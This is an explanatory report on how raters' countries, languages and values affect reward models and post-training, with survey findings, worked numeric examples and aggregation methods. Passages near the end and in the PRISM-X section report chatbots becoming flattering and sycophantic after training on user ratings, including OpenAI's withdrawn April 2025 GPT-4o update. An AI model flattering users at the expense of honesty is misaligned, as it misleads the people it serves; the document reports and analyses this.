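Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 adults for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling firm YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first posted their results in July 2025 and revised them in February 2026.

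Each person read 20 requests from a list of 60, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four short answers to each. One was the ordinary answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had the same model write the other three to reflect different values, two at opposite ends of a scale and one balanced between them.

In 70% of these sets, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study.

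- **Traditional against secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority. Secular-rational values stress reason and individual choice. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a traditional answer might wish them strength from their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.
- **Survival against self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress personal freedom, diversity and a say in decisions. If someone asks which electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece, an answer near the survival end might suggest something cheap and sturdy that will help at school. One near the other end might suggest a kit for making her own music.

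The apologetic message to the manager would probably fall on the traditional side, since it defers to authority.

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0 for a traditional answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one, then averaged each person's scores. They scored survival and self-expression the same way. In every country most people scored near the middle, but many fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The five countries' distributions looked so similar that the researchers concluded the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries on these requests.

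They suspect this is because the requests were ordinary and mostly unpolitical. Inglehart and Welzel had used questions about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) could use a person's answers to a values survey to identify which of five countries they came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A company that used such a survey to predict how Indians want a chatbot to plan a holiday could easily be wrong.

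### What the main result leaves out

The main analysis excluded every occasion on which someone picked Llama's ordinary answer, and here the countries differed a great deal.

| Country | Share of choices that went to Llama's ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Picking at random among four answers would give 25%. Llama's ordinary answers leaned strongly towards self-expression, so excluding them may have made Americans and Indians look more alike than they are. Including them shifted scores towards self-expression, although many people in every country stayed on the survival side.

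Indians may also have passed over the ordinary answer for reasons unrelated to values. Half of them read the answers in Hindi, and the translation could have made the ordinary answer less appealing. If some people read carelessly, India's figure would also have moved towards 25%.

The exclusion also left few choices to score each person by. An American who answered 20 requests would have seen about 14 that varied along one of the two dimensions. Removing 61% of those would have left five or six, or roughly three for each dimension. Someone who picked at random three times would score 0.33 or lower, or 0.67 or higher, about three times in four. So some of the spread within countries is due to chance, and the real disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. The averages for whole countries are much more reliable, because chance largely cancels out over 3,000 people.

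### Why a small difference between countries can matter

Even if most disagreement is within countries, a change in who uses a chatbot can still change the model. Statisticians divide the variation in people's choices into two parts:

total variance = average variance within countries + variance of the countries' averages

In the invented example, 40 in 100 existing raters and 70 in 100 newcomers preferred the apologetic draft. When a share p of a group picks one of two drafts, the variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 for the existing raters and 0.21 for the newcomers. If the groups are the same size, the average variance within them is 0.225. Each group's average is 0.15 from the overall average of 0.55, so the variance between the groups is 0.15², or 0.0225. That is only about 9% of the total variance, but adding the newcomers raised support for the apologetic draft from 40% to 55%, which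 put it ahead.

An ordinary reward model learns from the average preference of its pool of raters. If the averages in India and the United States were equal, doubling the number of Indian raters would leave the model's preferred draft unchanged, however much Indians disagreed among themselves. Adding Indian raters changes the model only on the kinds of request where the two averages differ. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of a difference on two broad dimensions, but their results don't rule one out on something narrower, such as how much to apologise at work.

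### The values in models' answers

The researchers also gave the 60 requests to 21 models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used GPT-4o to label the values in the answers, and its labels matched their own on 80% to 91% of test cases. The English answers were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

Zhang and colleagues got that figure by counting the people who matched or exceeded the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% chose answers that were, on average, more traditional or closer to survival values than any model's. Since people's scores depended on so few choices, the true share could differ noticeably from 41%. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and companies have replaced them several times since.

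In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models' answers varied a little more but mostly stayed secular-rational and self-expressive. In Hindi, some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, the small model Llama 3.1 8B emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

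Two people in Delhi who ask the same question in different languages may therefore choose among answers that express different values. A large share of Indian ChatGPT use seems to be in English, so many Indian raters probably see much the same range of answers as Americans do.

### Why more raters can't supply a missing answer

Suppose a woman in Pune tells a chatbot that she is struggling with a loss, and would like an answer that mentions prayer.

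1. The model writes four candidate responses, all secular.
2. She picks the warmest of them.
3. The company records that she preferred a warm secular answer to three cooler secular ones.
4. Training makes warm secular answers more likely, and the company learns nothing about prayer.

The formula for the reward model shows why extra raters don't help. Let q be how much she likes an answer for its warmth and clarity, t how traditional it is, and w how much she values tradition. Her liking for an answer is q + w × t. If answers A and B are equally traditional, her choice depends on

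[q(A) + w × t] − [q(B) + w × t] = q(A) − q(B)

and w disappears, just as a rater's leniency disappears when people compare two answers. If a million people in Pune rated the same four answers, the company still couldn't work out w. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, people "cannot select viewpoints that never enter the candidate set".

Developers usually have a model write each candidate answer separately, with some randomness in its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their everyday requests, on average only 15% of the sets of four answers included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably make the values more varied.

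To fix this, they asked for all four answers at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, though the instruction didn't mention either.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of candidate set. They took about 5,500 requests from the PRISM dataset and replaced the human raters with a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value, like a population in complete agreement. The table shows how often the judge preferred a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B to the original. A result of 50% means training had no effect on that value.

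| Value the judge favoured | Separate answers from one model | Separate answers from 21 models | Deliberately varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

These results come from direct preference optimisation. The other training methods also generally worked better with the varied answers. Using 21 models helped much less than asking one model for variety, because the 21 had similar values. The same judge chose the preferred answers and graded the results, so this tests whether training can learn the judge's preference, not whether people would like the outcome.

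Millions of new raters would still add some information, because about 15% of answer sets would include a traditional answer. If each of 10 million requests got a new set, that would be about 1.5 million sets. The other 8.5 million would add no information about tradition, and their share would stay the same however many people joined. The experiment suggests that this dilution badly weakens training, though nobody tested whether a much larger dataset would overcome it.

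Written feedback avoids the problem. If the woman in Pune replies "please mention prayer", she asks for something the model hadn't offered, and the method of Jin and colleagues could then use the rewritten answer as the preferred response. New users in India may therefore teach a company more about values by what they type than by what they click, provided the company doesn't filter out such requests as personal.

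Choosing which feedback to keep can cause a similar loss. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared the internal activity of small models as they processed the answers that PRISM's raters had chosen and rejected. The two kinds of answer were easier to tell apart before the models' post-training than after it. They suspect that models trained on one set of preferences become poor at judging another. If larger models have the same problem, a company that uses its current chatbot to select feedback could miss how its newest users' preferences differ from those of earlier users.

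### What PRISM found across 75 countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries but far fewer people. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models. Participants wrote their own requests, rated up to four answers on a sliding scale, and continued with the model they rated highest. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything.

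PRISM's sample was mostly Western, even though it covered many countries. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the United States and Britain supplied over 40% of participants and that over 65% were white. All participants had to speak English. Many countries had only a few participants, so PRISM is better for comparing broad regions than for describing preferences in India.

Models' rankings varied by region. Compared with their overall rankings, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random groups of 100 people were very noisy, so chance may explain some of these differences.

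People also disagreed when they asked the same thing. Among those who asked whether God exists, seven were religious and seven were not, and their ratings differed. In the nationally matched American sample, the most popular model would have been someone's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random, so a company that served only Americans would still have disappointed many of its users.

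Other evidence suggests that people share many of the preferences that training can learn. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, two years later to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings combined, and another had also learned each participant's own preferences. People liked both more than the original model, but they liked the personalized model only marginally more than the shared one.

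Some of the shared preferences were doubtful, since training made the models wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. If people in most countries reward flattery, adding raters from India would reinforce what American raters already encouraged. The small benefit from personalized training doesn't prove that individual tastes are alike. The typical PRISM participant had only six conversations, which may be too few to learn much about one person.

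### Separating values from topic, language and style

Average ratings can differ between countries simply because people ask about different things. In PRISM, for example, Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same requests in each country.

Language is harder to separate from values. The Indians in that survey chose whether to read in Hindi or English, and those who chose Hindi probably differed from the rest in schooling and region. If the two groups picked different answers, either the wording of the translation or differences between the readers could have been the cause. A better test would translate the same answers into both languages and randomly assign bilingual people to read them in one.

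Preferences about style can also look like differences in values. PRISM's participants gave higher scores to longer answers, numbered lists and answers that ended with a question. They gave lower scores to answers with more line breaks, to phrases such as "As an AI", and especially to refusals. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. But if a traditional answer is longer than a secular one, a rater who prefers longer answers will appear to prefer traditional values. A company could reduce this error by comparing answers of similar length and format.

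Two other studies found preferences that people seemed to share across places or languages. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), raters picked, 66.8% of the time, answers from which a model had removed harmful or biased content. Neither their location nor their language made a statistically significant difference, though a study can easily miss a small one. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), participants across 14 languages compared pairs of morals for short stories. They consistently preferred morals written by models to those written by people, and strongly preferred morals that came from the story in question. Both tasks are very different from choosing the tone of a message to a manager.

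People can also use the same word for different things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how PRISM's 1,500 participants described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value reached 25%. Some people who asked for truth wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted unpopular views that experts might reject. A company could therefore satisfy one group and annoy the other while believing it had given both what they asked for.

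The same analysis found some differences between regions. Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were 21 points more likely to ask for caution. Requests also differed by education and gender. People with graduate or professional degrees were 11 points less likely to ask for politeness, and men were 13 points less likely than women to ask for helpfulness or friendliness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat all these differences as leads for further research because they tested many combinations without predicting the results. People may also have left out a quality because they took it for granted.

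### Why subscribers may not share their country's average values

If education and gender affect what people want from a chatbot, the average preferences of Indians are a poor guide to those of India's ChatGPT users, who are unusually young, male and urban. YouGov's 3,000 respondents represented the country much better than those users do.

Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they collected Community Alignment, the public preference dataset that followed their survey. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. They used their sampling method to show raters a wider range of values. They also set targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the recruiting firm could not meet them all.

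Of the 1,192 Indian raters, 74% were aged 18 to 34, 69% were men, and about 82% had completed post-secondary education. All needed some English because the instructions were in English. A subset of 775 had nearly equal numbers of men and women, but two thirds were still under 35.

India also supplied 192,696 of the roughly 583,000 preference pairs in the version of the dataset prepared for *PALMs* (2026), almost twice as many as the United States. A developer who trained on all of them without reweighting would give India a third of the influence. That share would mainly reflect how many people the researchers recruited there and how much each person did, so even a carefully designed dataset can give a country influence that nobody specifically chose.

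None of these studies directly compares the values of young urban Indians with those of other Indians, so the size and direction of any difference are unknown. The invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose young people in cities make up 20% of Indian adults, and 50 in 100 of them prefer the apologetic draft, compared with 75 in 100 of everyone else. The national figure is

0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 75 = 70

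If young people in cities make up 80% of subscribers, the figure for subscribers is

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55

Among existing raters, 40 in 100 prefer the apology. If Indian raters matched the national average, the gap would be 30 points, and they would need to supply a third of all comparisons to make the two drafts equally popular. If they shared the subscribers' tastes, the gap would be only 15 points, and they would need to supply two thirds.

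## How training combines conflicting preferences

When raters disagree, ordinary post-training tends to make the chatbot give the more popular answer almost every time, rather than in proportion to its support. One country's share of the ratings can therefore grow a lot with little visible effect, until a small further increase changes the chatbot's usual answer. The share at which this happens depends on which answers people compare, how the starting model behaves and whether the company gives some raters more weight than others.

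### From many opinions to one score

A reward model gives each answer a single score, however much raters disagreed about it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a share p of raters choose answer A over answer B, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). The formula doesn't account for who the raters are, so if a rater in Pune prefers A and a rater in Ohio prefers B, it treats their choices as two noisy measurements of the same quality.

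When there are more than two answers, the reward model has to reconcile many comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in an idealised case, the model ranks answers by Borda score. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives, with those that appear more often in the comparisons counting for more.

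When the rewards fit the data as well as possible, the average win rate they predict for each answer equals its real average win rate, or Borda score. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

The result applies to one request at a time. It assumes that the company has enough comparisons to know how the whole pool of raters would choose between any two answers, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

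### A worked example

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, and raters compare a faith-based answer with a secular one. In country 1, 30% of raters prefer the faith-based answer. In country 2, 60% do. These numbers are invented. If country 2 supplies a share s of the ratings, pooled support for the faith-based answer is

0.3 × (1 − s) + 0.6 × s

When country 2's share of the ratings rises from 10% to 40%, support for the competing answer rises from 33% to 42%, and the secular answer's reward lead falls from ln(67/33), or 0.71, to 0.32.

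Reinforcement then turns that lead into behaviour. If training finds the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model,

probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1. A lead of 0.71 becomes odds of about 1,200 to 1, and a lead of 0.32 becomes odds of about 25 to 1.

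| Country 2's share of ratings | Support for the faith-based answer | Secular answer's reward lead | How often the secular answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 0.71 | 99.9% |
| 40% | 42% | 0.32 | 96% |
| 60% | 48% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 70% | 51% | −0.04 | 40% |
| 90% | 57% | −0.28 | 6% |

Raising country 2's share of the ratings from 10% to 40% makes the secular answer only 4 percentage points less common, but raising it from 40% to 70% makes that answer 56 points less common. The ranking of the two answers reverses when country 2 supplies more than two thirds of the ratings, because pooled support for the non-secular answer then passes 50%.

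India's share of ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about one in eight to perhaps one in six during 2026. If Indian raters had country 2's tastes, everyone else had country 1's, and ratings were proportional to user numbers, the secular answer's frequency would have fallen only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Large changes in the user mix can have very little effect while a preference is far from the threshold.

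One answer appears almost every time because of the reinforcement step, not the reward model. With β at 1, the secular answer would appear 67% and then 58% of the time, matching its support among raters. With a small β, the model shifts much further towards the highest-scoring answer, which turns a modest lead into an overwhelming one.

The starting model matters too. Suppose it already gives the secular answer 19 times out of 20. With β at 0.1, country 2 would have to supply about 91% of the ratings, instead of two thirds, to make the two answers equally common. A starting model that leans secular is plausible, since the models Zhang and colleagues tested gave mostly secular answers in English.

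### When raters can choose a compromise

When there are only two answers, the one with the higher Borda score is the one most raters prefer, but with three it may not be. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with five people ranking three colours. The same rankings could apply to answers to the grieving user, with a third answer that is mostly secular but mentions prayer as something that might help.

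- Three people like the secular answer best, then the compromise, then the faith-based answer.
- Two people like the compromise best, then the faith-based answer, then the secular one.

Each answer appears in ten comparisons. The compromise wins seven, the secular answer six and the faith-based answer two. The reward model therefore ranks the compromise first, even though three of the five people prefer the secular answer. Without the faith-based answer, the secular one would have won by three votes to two.

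Let x be the share of raters who rank the answers as the second group does. If all three answers come up equally often, the compromise has a Borda score of (1 + x) / 2 and the secular answer has 1 − x, so the compromise leads once x passes one third. In the worked example, support for the faith-based answer over the secular one rose from 33% to 42%. If those supporters ranked the compromise first and everyone else ranked it second, the answer the reward model scores highest would switch from the secular one to the compromise, even though the two-answer version hardly moved over the same range.

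Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that some people love and others dislike, and that its critics object to the bland results. So if a wave of new users does change a chatbot, the chatbot could well give everyone vaguer answers rather than the answers the newcomers like most.

Other ways of combining votes would move the threshold back to half. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the raters' choices on each pair of answers to a majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, the secular answer wins both of its comparisons until x reaches 50%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour maximal lotteries. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, a maximal lottery always picks it; otherwise, it chooses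 at random among the leading answers. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model towards this result by having it compete against other versions of itself.

Borda is only a rough guide to real reward models. Pooled preferences can form a cycle, with two thirds of raters preferring A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. To match each result, a reward model would have to score the preferred answer ln 2 higher than the other, but the differences around a cycle must add up to zero, so no set of scores fits all three. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out that a reward model also scores answers through a learned summary of the text. A crude summary might treat the secular answer and the compromise as the same. A finer one would separate them but also expose more cycles that no scores can fit.

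### An experiment with mixed opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran an experiment much like the worked example. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, or evangelical Protestants and everyone else, gave different majority answers. They trained three small open models on 11 mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's, and counted how often each model gave each group's answer.

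On questions that the training data had covered in different words, the models usually favored the majority by more than its share of the data. For the most extreme combination of model and method, the excess averaged 18 percentage points across the uneven mixtures, compared with 25 for a model that always sided with the larger group. On questions that training had not covered, the models moved in the same direction but less far. Most of that movement came as one group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and changes outside that range made little difference.

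The exaggeration also depended on the training method. It was weakest when the last stage was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. Models trained to reason before answering gave answers that matched the mixture fairly closely. Many current chatbots also reason first, so the worked example may overstate how completely the popular answer dominates.

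When a model already had a preference, direct preference optimisation with the same penalty weight of 0.1 left much of it in place, even when the new data was evenly balanced. To undo a strong preference, a clear majority of the new data had to favour the other side. Another round of training on worked examples removed the preference much more easily. A company that keeps adjusting an existing model with new ratings may therefore preserve the tastes of its earlier users for some time after the user mix has changed.

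Preferences also spread from one model to another. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models only on larger models' answers to tasks such as school maths problems, and the smaller models picked up some of the larger models' opinions. If ratings from one country did change a chatbot, the change could reach models that were never trained directly on those ratings.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions, American groups and models far smaller than ChatGPT. It also represented each group by its majority answer, so it left out disagreement within groups.

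### Local and global effects

In the worked example, requests from both countries look the same. But if people in country 2 write in their own language or mention a local festival, the reward model can learn to score answers to their requests differently. With enough ratings from each country, country 2 would get the faith-based answer 98% of the time and country 1 would still get the secular one, regardless of country 2's share of the pool.

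In a more realistic, mixed case, country 2 supplies 40% of the ratings and half of its requests show where they come from. Among the requests that look the same everywhere, country 2's share falls to 25%, and support for the faith-based answer is 37.5% instead of 42%. People's preferences affect others less when their requests are easier to recognise. A large share of Indian use seems to be in English, so many requests from Delhi may be hard to tell apart from requests from Ohio.

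Training a preference in one language can still change a model's answers in others. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used English-language party manifestos to train two multilingual models towards left-wing or right-wing views. They then asked the models about political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and found that the models' opinions had shifted almost equally in all five languages.

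That experiment had no training data expressing opposing preferences in the other four languages. A company that trains on ratings from many countries does have such data, which could help the model keep each language's preferences separate. The experiment also used only Western European languages. Earlier research that Weeber and colleagues review found that training changed a model's cultural values more in some languages than in others, but with no consistent difference between Western and non-Western languages.

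Training a model in Hindi might also affect its responses in some unexpected languages. In *MET* (2026), training a small model on moral reasoning in Hindi improved its performance in Korean by 2.1 points, and training in Korean also improved its performance in Hindi. Both languages put the verb at the end of the sentence. Cultural similarity did not predict which languages helped each other. The study measured skill at a task rather than preferences, but it suggests that a habit learned from Hindi ratings could spread beyond India, and not necessarily to culturally similar countries first.

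Indian raters' preferences are therefore most likely to affect answers to users in Ohio when the request is in English and gives no sign of where it came from. An example is "Write a message to my manager saying I can't work on Sunday."

### How much people care

Choices between answers show how many people prefer each one but much less about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 58 of 100 raters slightly prefer the secular answer, valuing it at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the faith-based answer at 0.5. The other 42 strongly prefer the faith-based answer, valuing it at 0.9 and the secular answer at 0.2. If everyone picks their favourite, the secular answer wins by 58 to 42, but its average value to the raters is 0.43, compared with 0.67 for the faith-based answer.

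Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss as

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility after training

Utility is how much an answer is worth to a person. In the example, the distortion is 0.67 / 0.43, or about 1.6. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst distortion each training method could produce in any population of users.

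They assume that people are somewhat inconsistent and choose A over B with probability

σ(k × (u(A) − u(B)))

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, u is a person's utility for an answer and k is how sharply their choices follow it. This inconsistency turns out to be useful. With k at 5, the 58 mild raters would pick the secular answer only 62% of the time, while the 42 strong ones would pick the faith-based answer 97% of the time. The faith-based answer would then win 63% of all comparisons, and training would choose the better answer after all.

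The information runs out when preferences are strong, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. Someone who gains 0.8 from an answer and someone who gains 1.0 make nearly identical choices. Gölz and colleagues prove that, when each person gives one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

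At k = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get well under half the average utility they could have had. Nash learning achieves this bound. For an ordinary reward model, the worst case is at least about k when k is large, which is roughly twice the bound. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the Borda rule never does worse than twice the bound, or about 5.1 at k = 5.

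That ceiling applies only if training can move the model any distance from the original. If the model has to stay close, the ordinary method's worst case can grow exponentially with k. For example, the reward model may have learned mostly from comparisons with one very common answer, and so score two rarer answers wrongly. If the original model almost never gives the common answer, training has to choose between the two wrongly scored ones.

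Researchers construct these worst cases on purpose, and typical losses could be much smaller. The cases still matter for subsidised plans, because a newcomer with a mild preference can count for nearly as much as an existing user with a strong one. Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people would not fix this, but collecting more than one from each person might. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between people with strong opposing preferences. OpenAI could link ratings from the same account, but an ordinary reward model does not use the rater's identity.

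The average result can also be good while the result for one country is bad. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best possible guarantee can hold for several chosen groups at once without requiring far more data.

### Reweighting the raters

If country 2 supplies 40% of the ratings and the company reweights them so that the country counts for 18%, support for the faith-based answer falls from 42% to about 35%. A company can also reweight by duplicating ratings from under-represented groups, as *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) proposes.

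Increasing a small group's weight makes the result noisier. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 ratings come from country 2 and the company still wants it to count for 18%. Each of those 20 ratings gets a weight of 9, and the whole pool becomes about as informative as 434 equally weighted ratings. The usual formula for this is

effective number of ratings = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested reweighting the PRISM dataset to match the adult population of the United States. One version of the model was trained on ratings from all 1,394 raters, weighted by each rater's chance of being drawn for a representative panel. Another was trained only on ratings from a single panel of 145 people. GPT-5.2 compared the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults helped write.

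The model trained on weighted ratings beat the one trained on unweighted ratings just 52.0% of the time. The panel's model beat it 61.8% of the time, despite using only 5,737 of the 57,750 available comparisons.

The gap between those two results is odd because Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone is equivalent to averaging over all the panels that could have been drawn. They drew only one panel for the main experiment, and it may have done well by chance. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, so nationality is unlikely to explain its success. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of raters matters than that this way of choosing them works.

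The method also counts each rater equally before applying the weights, so people who rate more often gain no extra influence. A company using it would need to record who gave each rating. If the weights were based on more than country, the company would also need to collect details such as age and education, which many users might prefer not to share.

### Proportional answers and separate models

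Reweighting changes how much each group's preferences count, but training can still produce a model that gives nearly everyone the winning answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* because a tiny change in a nearly tied vote can completely reverse the model's behaviour. They propose a method that makes each answer's frequency reflect the share of people who like it best. In the worked example, a fully proportional model would give the faith-based answer 33% of the time at first and 42% after country 2's share had grown. There would be no threshold at which the model switched from one answer to the other, and a group could guarantee its favourite answer only if it made up the whole population.

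With three or more answers, pairwise choices are not enough to work out exactly how many people like each one best, since different populations can produce the same results. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the range of possible shares and guarantee each group's favourite answer only a fraction of that group's share. Their method also has a setting that moves the model back towards the majority's choice.

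Proportional answers have an obvious cost, because the chatbot doesn't know which users want which answer. If 42% of people want the faith-based answer and a model gives it at random 42% of the time, the share of people who get the answer they prefer is

0.42² + 0.58² = 0.51

Giving everyone the secular answer would satisfy 58% of them. Proportionality is more attractive when a person asks for several suggestions, because one reply can then include both kinds of answer.

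A separate model or reward model for each group can work better if the company can tell which group a user belongs to. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's choices, which tends to follow the majority, and trains a copy further on a minority group's choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) lets groups share part of what the reward model learns. In its test with two invented groups, one wanting short answers and the other short, cheerful ones, this helped the minority without hurting the majority.

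The table applies these approaches to the worked example, with country 2 supplying 40% of both ratings and users.

| Approach | How often the faith-based answer appears | People who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary training | 4% | 57% |
| One model, proportional answers | 42% | 51% |
| A separate model for each country | Almost never in country 1, 98% in country 2 | 66% |

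Separate models would still disappoint 40% of people in country 2, who would get religious consolation because of where they live. Each model would also have fewer ratings to learn from. Asking the grieving user whether they want an answer that mentions faith would avoid the problem, but people would soon tire of a chatbot that asked such questions before every reply.

A company could also limit how much any group loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise average welfare while keeping the harm to each person or group below a chosen level. To use this method, the company must state how much each person's welfare counts, which ordinary training leaves implicit. The method also needs separate estimates of people's preferences and assumes that a fixed set of features of the answers can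 explain those preferences.

### Whose preferences to aim for

Each of these corrections requires a decision about what the ratings should represent. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may apply the company's own standards on its behalf, provide evidence about something such as whether an answer is harmful, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. If raters only apply the company's standards, the company probably has no reason to change how it weights their ratings because a minority has different tastes. If they provide evidence or represent the public, it may have a reason.

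Even a company that wants to represent people has to decide which people to count, such as all its users, only its paying users or the world's population. Suppose country 2 has 40% of a chatbot's users after a giveaway, 5% of its paying users and 18% of the world's population, and country 1 stands for everyone else. The three-answer version of the example then gives different results depending on which group the company counts.

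| Target | Raters who prefer the faith-based answer to the secular one | Highest-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 42% | Compromise |
| Paying users | 31.5% | Secular |
| Humanity | 35.4% | Compromise |

If there were only two answers, the secular one would win under all three targets. The choice of target matters most when two answers have nearly equal scores.

The case for counting all users is that they are the ones who read the answers. On this view, a free plan brings in people the chatbot ought to serve, so it doesn't distort the feedback, and giving these users less weight because they didn't pay would make the chatbot worse for them. The weakness is that the preferences used in training then depend on where a company spends its marketing budget, so a user in Ohio could get a different answer because Google signed a deal with Jio.

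Paying users fund the service, and a company that wants renewals has reason to please them. But weighting preferences by payment would give Indian users almost no influence during a free year, then restore it only to those who could afford ₹399 a month. It would also undercount users who pay nothing but bring in advertising revenue.

Humanity's preferences are the best target for questions that affect people who never use the chatbot, such as what it tells users about a religious minority or how it drafts a message that someone else will receive. But the people who ask for a spreadsheet should probably decide its layout. A company could reasonably use different targets for different kinds of request.

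Growth in India has brought the mix of countries among ChatGPT's users closer to that of the world's population. Within India, users match the country's population much less closely, and weighting the ratings cannot add the preferences of farmers in Bihar who have never rated an answer.

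## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering people. This is the best public evidence that users' ratings can change how a chatbot behaves for everyone. It doesn't show whether ratings from users in one country can have that effect, because OpenAI published nothing about where the ratings came from.

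According to a popular but unverified story, Croatian users changed ChatGPT's behaviour by giving it too many thumbs down. OpenAI's investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins is better evidence on whether a reward meant for one group of users affects others.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation.

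The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this as a problem of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI described a milder warning in its longer account, dated 2 May 2025. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although the Model Spec discourages it. The company released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

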